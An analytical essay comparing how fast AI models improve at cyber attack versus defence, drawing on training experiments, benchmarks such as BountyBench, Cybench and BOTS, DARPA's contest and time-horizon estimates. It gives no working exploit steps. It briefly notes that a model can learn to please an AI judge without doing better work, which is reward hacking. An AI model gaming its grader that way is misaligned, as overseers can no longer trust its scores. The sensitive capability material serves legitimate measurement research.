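| Area | Training tasks | Checker | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
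|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering known flaws | About 1,000 | Fixed rules | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Programming | About 3,000 | Tests that run the code | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Office work | About 1,000 | A judge with a list of criteria | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Web design | About 2,000 | Visual grading | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 15.7 points in security and a little over 8 in each of the other areas. That seems to favour security, but the model also had the most room to improve there. Dividing each gain by the distance to a perfect score gives

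security: 15.7 ÷ (100 − 31.3) ≈ 23%

programming: 8.3 ÷ (100 − 51.6) ≈ 17%

office work: 8.4 ÷ (100 − 62.2) ≈ 22%

web design: 8.4 ÷ (100 − 64.0) ≈ 23%

By this measure, the model learned about as much from judges as from the strict security checker. It learned least in programming, which had automatic tests and the most tasks.

These percentages are a rough guide, because a point may be harder to gain on one test than on another, and the runs may have used different amounts of computing power. A model can also learn to please a judge without doing better work. That is unlikely to fully explain the gain in office work, because the model trained on office work also raised its score from 37.1 to 52.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses automatic tests to check command-line tasks. The experiment did not include patching security flaws or detecting intruders, so it cannot show whether models learn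 those more slowly.

### Security skill from general training

A model can improve at security without being trained specifically for it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues attribute this improvement to general progress rather than explicit training, and add that the same progress made the model much better at patching. Verifiable rewards may still have contributed, because ordinary programming is also easy to check.

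The order in which the skills appeared also fits the argument poorly. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Exploits are easier to check than patches, yet this model was better at patching. The likely reason is that exploits are harder to write. The patches may also have looked better than they were, since weak checks accept many wrong ones.

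Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides a more direct test. Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that any cyber skill the model has probably reflects general progress. In Anthropic's own test on open-source software, reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, almost the same as the 80% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

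General training therefore seems to have been enough for finding flaws, but not for matching Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If Mythos 5 had extra practice at exploitation, the gap would be evidence that targeted training helps attackers. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Mythos 5 had this practice. Mythos 5 might also be the stronger model overall, although Opus 5 matched or beat it on many tests outside security.

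Targeted practice is not essential for a high score. Opus 5 scored 70.0 on ExploitBench, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had trained on security tasks, scored 47.9. The two models had nearly equal programming scores on DeepSWE, so such scores do not fully predict exploit skill.

### Teaching skills without an automatic checker

Developers have other ways to teach a skill that a program cannot score. The simplest is to have an expert or a capable model demonstrate the task, then train the new model to reproduce each step. A company could use its analysts' past investigations as demonstrations. This method requires a person or model that can already do the task, and the new model will also copy any mistakes. But it can work better than training with a checker, as it did for unfamiliar attacks in Canale's experiment with sorting alerts.

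In distillation, a model learns by imitating another model, called the teacher. Imitating its teacher, MiMo, raised the small model's security score by 25.6 points, more than the later reinforcement learning did. But MiMo had itself trained with the crash checker, so this shows that a skill learned from a checker can be passed on, not that MiMo could have learned it without one.

Xiaomi's last training stage, called MOPD2, uses distillation for skills that are hard to check. Xiaomi first trains a separate teacher model for each area, using reinforcement learning where good checkers exist and high-quality demonstrations elsewhere. The main model then makes its own attempts, and a teacher gives feedback on each token in those attempts. This feedback is much more detailed than the single score basic GRPO gives a whole attempt.

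On long tasks, a teacher that learned from demonstrations may give unreliable feedback, because the main model can make several mistakes and reach a situation unlike anything in the demonstrations. Xiaomi avoids this by starting the main model partway through a recorded demonstration and asking it to write only the next turn. A recording with 40 turns provides 40 starting points. Xiaomi proposes the method for uses such as long game-development projects and scientific research. It could also suit security investigations, but Xiaomi does not report trying that. Xiaomi's final scores also do not separate the effect of this stage from that of the earlier ones.

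Developers can also replace the checker with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that an attempt should meet. For example, an incident report might have to correctly name the first account the intruder used. In Xiaomi's office tasks, programs check criteria such as the values in a database, and an AI judge assesses the more open-ended ones. Xiaomi compares repeated judgements from several models to find ambiguous criteria. A reviewing agent then studies attempts by stronger and weaker models and corrects criteria that reject good work or accept bad work. Xiaomi also tests the rubric with answers that look right but do not complete the task.

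For web design, where many different answers can be good, a judge compares the attempts in a group and rewards the better ones. Xiaomi gave visual design more than three times as large a share of its training tasks as security, so the difficulty of checking designs did not stop it from investing in them. Grading accounted for 12.7%, or about $330,000, of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

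A rubric or judge helps most when an expert would recognise good work on sight. It cannot reveal whether the network had an intruder whom nobody noticed, and it can reject correct patches. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude compared patches by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the developers' own and judged only 15% equivalent. Anthropic warns that some of the others may also have been correct.

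### What developers choose to train

Progress also depends on which skills developers want their models to have. For Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic had a small research team work on improving the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, patch them and test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 35.9% for a model released about seven months earlier. Part of this gain may have come from the defensive training, since attack and defence use many of the same skills, but Anthropic did not separate the effect of that training from general progress.

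In 2026, Anthropic became more cautious about training its general models in security. ITPro quotes the company as saying it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic then avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and it describes Claude Sonnet 5 as not optimised for cyber capabilities. If the excluded tasks include finding and patching flaws, this policy also removes some training that would help defenders.

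OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. It also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login details. It later trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on exploits too.

Both companies also limit who can use these skills. With GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI began an invitation-only trial of more permissive models for vetted defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed access that would let developers automate GPT-5.3-Codex at scale. Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic blocks it from searching compiled programs for them, writing exploits or breaking into networks to test them. Approved security professionals can get a version with fewer restrictions. These restrictions control what users can do with a model, not what it has learned, so if testers left them on, a low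 score may reflect the restrictions.

Defenders can also use a checker without retraining a model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a way to automatically improve the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. In each round, the model tries several times to patch each flaw in a batch, a checker runs every patch, and the results guide changes to the harness. This works even with models whose weights the developer keeps private, but a harness built for one model may not suit another.

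### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published study that trains copies of one model on matched attack and defence tasks. Benchmark scores cannot substitute for one, partly because they mostly measure attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about 15 cyber benchmarks, of which only CTI-REALM, which scores detection rules, is explicitly about defence.

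Researchers could build a matched study from old vulnerabilities. For many of these, public records include the flawed program, an input that triggers the flaw and the developers' fix. One copy of a model would practise writing exploits for a set of flaws, and another would practise patching the same flaws with the same amount of computing power. The researchers would then test both copies on exploiting and patching new flaws. These tests would directly measure any improvement in patching that came from practising exploits.

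Exploiting a flaw is often harder than fixing it, so the two copies might start with very different success rates. Because models learn fastest when they succeed about half the time, the researchers would need to choose flaws on which both copies start with similar success rates. They should also train a third copy on patching with a weaker checker, such as one that reruns only the original input. Comparing the two patching copies would show how much the checker matters when the task stays the same. Xiaomi has released its small model, about 1,000 security tasks and its training software, so other researchers could start from these and add the exploit and patch checkers.

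## Measured progress on attack and defence

Until someone runs a matched training study, the best available evidence is how quickly finished models have improved at attack and defence tasks. If the argument is right, attack skill should grow faster than defence skill. Benchmark scores can help to show whether it has, though they cannot show why a model improved.

### What a fair comparison needs

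A fair comparison would test the same models on attack and defence, with the same budget and harness. The tasks on both sides would take skilled people about the same time, and the checkers would be equally strict. Researchers would also have to test models released at several different dates, because they can't calculate a rate of progress from a single round of scores.

Strictness matters most for patches. If a test accepts a share a of the wrong patches, then

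measured success = share correct + a × (1 − share correct)

Suppose that one version of a model exploits 20% of flaws and the next exploits 60%, while the share of flaws it patches correctly rises from 20% to 30%. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the researchers measure | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Correct patches, with a perfect test | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
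| Patches that pass a test with a = 0.6 | 68% | 72% | +4 points |
| Patches that pass if a rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 52% | 86% | +34 points |

The later version exploits twice as many flaws as it correctly patches, but either weak test makes it look better at patching than at exploitation. In the last row, patching also seems to improve almost as fast as exploitation. That case is realistic, because PatchBench's weakest check accepted a larger share of the wrong patches from the best agent than from all 11 agents combined.

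A benchmark that is too easy hides growth in another way. Suppose 80 of its 100 tasks take an expert up to an hour and the other 20 take up to eight hours. A model that can do one-hour tasks scores 80%. The next model can do eight-hour tasks and scores 100%, and the one after that can do 64-hour tasks but also scores 100%. Each new model handles tasks eight times as long as the last, but the score rises by 20 points and then stops. Many attack benchmarks are now close to the point where scores stop rising. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

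*Cybersecurity AI* reports contests between AI agents that meet several of the conditions for a fair comparison. The same model (Claude Sonnet 4) attacked and defended identical machines in the same 15-minute matches. Of 46 teams, 13 (28.3%) broke into the opponent's machine.

| What counts as a successful defence | Teams that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The team patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
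| It also kept its services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded about twice or about half as often as attackers, depending on how success is defined. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU security law, calls the results under the stricter definitions an equilibrium, but 46 teams are too few to show that the two sides are equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack. The starting positions were also unequal, since defenders had administrator access to their own machine while attackers had only a network address.

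*Certifying Ghosts* also argues that defence will keep pace with attack because both draw on the same ability. These contests cannot test that claim because they involved only one model at one date.

### Exploiting and patching the same flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, compared the two skills on the same software. They set up 25 real open-source systems containing 40 known flaws, each of which had earned its finder a reward, or bounty, of between $10 and $30,485. Every flaw provides three tasks:

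- **Detect:** The agent gets the program with no hint about its flaws and must write an exploit. The exploit passes if it works on the current version and fails on at least one version with a known flaw fixed. It also passes if it does obvious damage, such as making the server unavailable.
- **Exploit:** The agent gets a report on one flaw and must cause a particular effect. The exploit has to work on the current version and fail on the patched one.
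- **Patch:** The agent gets details of the flaw and must change the code so that the researchers' own exploit fails. Their tests and health checks must still pass.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which had a flaw that let users delete other organisations' projects. A successful exploit logged in as one user and deleted another user's project. A successful patch added a condition to the database command so that it deletes only projects belonging to the user's organisation. The researchers wrote a program to score the attempts by checking whether the project still exists. Adding each system or task by hand took up to tens of hours.

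The table shows the share of the 40 flaws on which each agent succeeded within three attempts. The first three agents use ready-made coding tools, and the custom agent is a simpler harness that the researchers wrote.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
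| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

On average, the agents exploited 47% of the flaws and patched 63%, but the coding tools account for almost all of that gap. When o3 ran in the custom agent instead of Codex CLI, its patch score fell by 55 points and its exploit score by only 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the coding tools' functions for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Among the five custom agents, three were better at exploiting flaws and two at patching them. Codex CLI with o3 also refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, which would lower its exploit score if most of those refusals came on attack tasks.

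The patch test is also fairly lenient, because it uses only one exploit for each flaw. Zhang and colleagues accept that some passing patches may leave part of the flaw in place or break other code. In PatchBench, stricter checks cut Codex's success rate from 97.2% to 59.2%. A proportional cut would lower o3's patch score in Codex CLI from 90% to about 55%, not far above its exploit score of 47.5%. This correction is probably too large, because PatchBench selected flaws that are easy to patch in the wrong place.

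Detection was by far the hardest task. The best agent detected only 5 of the 40 flaws. All eight agents together detected flaws worth $9,700 in bounties, and $18,705 when the researchers told them the general type of weakness to look for. In early 2025, then, agents had much more trouble finding flaws than exploiting or patching them, and attackers and defenders both need to find flaws.

BountyBench doesn't show how fast models improved, because the ones it tested came out within a few months of one another. Its results are evidence against the idea that models at the time were generally better at attack than defence.

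### Spending more on attacks and investigations

In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues compared attack with a different defensive skill, investigating an intrusion. They used the same basic harness for both and changed only the tools. The attack tasks were 39 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. The defence tasks came from the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public exercise from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. The model answers 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. After each wrong answer it gets a hint, which reduces the points it can still earn.

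Each attempt at a challenge or question had a spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% on Cybench with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On BOTS, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Higher scores on BOTS were possible, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%.

Kassianik and colleagues also worked out what several models would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80. The table shows how much each model's score rose from spending beyond that limit, with 95% intervals in brackets.

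| Model | Cybench at $0.80 | Gain from more spending | BOTS at $0.80 | Gain from more spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | +10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | +18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% | +2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | +2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% | +6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |

DeepSeek v4 Flash was the only model that had plenty of room to improve at both attack and defence and clearly gained more from extra spending on attack. Claude Opus 4.8 was already near the top of BOTS, and GPT-5.5, which was already near the top of Cybench, gained more on defence. The researchers explain that extra money on Cybench typically pays for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start. On BOTS, it often pays for more searches after the model has missed the key evidence.

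These results show only what a larger budget does for one model. Two pairs of models in the same study give a rough idea of how fast new models improve.

| Models | Cybench | BOTS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash → Qwen 3.7 Max | 35.9% → 71.8% | 41.6% → 73.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash → GLM 5.2 | 25.6% → 73.5% | 38.4% → 68.2% |

Attack improved more than defence in both pairs, by 4.5 points for Qwen and 18.1 for GLM. This supports the prediction only weakly. Developers often use the name "Flash" for their smaller, cheaper models, so the changes within each pair probably reflect differences in model size as well as progress over time.

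The scores also need care because models refuse some tasks and their results vary between runs. Refusals account for the lowest attack scores. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, but reached 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Over the same period, its BOTS score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and the other two GPT-5.6 models fell by similar amounts. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute these changes to the verification alone, because OpenAI's systems may have changed too. Whatever the cause, a model's score can change by 12 points or more between runs, which is larger than many gaps between rival models.

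Leaked answers are a problem on the defensive side. BOTS has been public since 2017. Given only the questions, without tools or logs, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6%. The high scores suggest that some models had seen the answers in training, although they do not prove it. Cybench's challenges are also public, so memorised answers may have inflated scores on it too.

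The BOTS set-up also made the investigation easier, because the researchers supplied earlier questions and their answers for 23 of the 31 questions, as the original exercise does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.2% with this context but still no tools. The top score of 93.9% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would investigate a new incident from the beginning. Scores have been far lower on open-ended threat hunting, where models start without a question.

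### Two rounds of DARPA's contest

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how well AI systems find and patch flaws, first in a 2024 semi-final and then in a 2025 final. In the semi-final, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them (DARPA, 2024). The table compares the two rounds, using DARPA's corrected figures.

| Result | 2024 semi-final | 2025 final | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
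| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% | 49 points | 2.3 times |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% | 43 points | 2.7 times |
| Found flaws that were patched | 68% | 80% | 12 points | 1.2 times |

Whether finding or patching appears to have grown faster depends on the measure, because the gains were similar and there are only two dates to compare. Finding gained more percentage points, but patching grew by a larger factor. The share of flaws the systems missed fell from 63% in the semi-final to 14% in the final, a proportionally larger drop than in the share they left unpatched, which fell from 75% to 32%.

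The two rounds also differed in difficulty. Nearly 40 systems took part in the semi-final, and only the seven best teams reached the final, where they faced different programs. Finalists also had a year to improve their software, so better AI models explain only part of the gain. In the semi-final, 11 of the 15 patches were for C programs and four were for Java programs, but in the final the systems did about equally well in both languages.

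The contest is good evidence that automated patching improved quickly once teams had a reason to work on it. The scoring rewarded patches more than discoveries, and the prizes totalled $29.5 million. But we cannot tell from the contest whether defence kept up with attack, because teams did not have to exploit the flaws.

### How long a task models can complete

Researchers can measure growth in attack ability using time horizons instead of percentage scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert needs. Researchers time experts on a range of tasks or estimate how long they would take. They then test the model on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its success rate to task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR developed this method for software tasks.

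Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes an early estimate that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes on attack tasks, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later tested models with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours.

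Those two horizons cannot belong to one trend, because growing from six minutes to three hours in less than a year would mean doubling in under three months, much faster than either study estimated. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. For example, Peters gave models a single attempt, whereas Lyptus gave them two million tokens per task. Horizons are therefore most useful for comparing models within one study.

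The UK AI Security Institute reports its own series of measurements in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which uses the stricter 80% threshold. At that threshold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The last column of the table converts each doubling time of d months into a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d).

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
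|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, Peters | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Attack, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Attack, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Attack, Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software, METR's data as analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

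Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because its tasks were too easy for these models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

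The most useful comparison in the table is between attack and general software work. Their horizons doubled at similar rates, with software slightly faster. If attack had a special advantage in training, its horizon should have grown faster than that of software. The result fits the view that attack skill has mostly grown along with general skill in coding and working independently. But programming also has automatic tests, so the comparison cannot show whether skills without good checkers have improved more slowly.

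Attack scores have continued to rise since then. In tests by Irregular, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A test with a single goal can exaggerate progress, because a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first.

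There appears to be no published time horizon for defensive tasks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work with AI. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reported that language models had cut one reconstruction of events from days to hours, but nobody had timed people doing the same work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* concludes that such accounts do not show that either side has an advantage.

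Researchers could measure a time horizon for some defensive tasks. They could time experts patching old flaws, then score models with checks as strict as PatchBench's. They could also time analysts investigating staged incidents that have known answers and that no model has seen. Watching a network for intruders fits the method less well, because the work has no natural end and speed matters less than how much the defender misses.

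### Attack is easier to measure as well as to train

Benchmarks, like training, need a way to score attempts, and flags are much easier to check than patches or investigations. Researchers have therefore built more attack benchmarks and built them earlier. Among the benchmarks for AI agents that Kassianik and colleagues review, the first capture-the-flag benchmark dates from 2023, while the defensive ones date from 2025 and 2026. The team could run an existing version of Cybench in their testing software, but had to write their own version of BOTS because they found no public one for that software.

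Ease of scoring is one reason for the imbalance. Another is that governments and AI companies test for attack skill to find out whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. A developer needs tests of attack to decide whether a model meets this definition, but could decide without measuring how well the model defends.

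This imbalance makes rapid progress easier to see in attack than in defence. Two years of attack scores can show a trend, but a defensive benchmark published in 2026 cannot, unless someone also runs it on older models. A lack of measured progress in defence is therefore only weak evidence that defence is not improving.

Benchmarks tend to measure whatever is easiest to score. Most attack benchmarks leave out stealth, and in most investigation benchmarks the model is told at the start that something has happened. If models are worst at the parts that aren't scored, the available scores overstate both attack and defence, and nobody knows which they overstate more.

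The figures support the claim that attack skill has grown very fast, with horizons doubling roughly every five months in most recent estimates. They do not show that it has grown faster than patching. In DARPA's contest, patching improved about as much as finding flaws did, and it may have started from a higher level. There is no measured growth rate for detecting intruders, although defence should fall furthest behind there if the argument is right.
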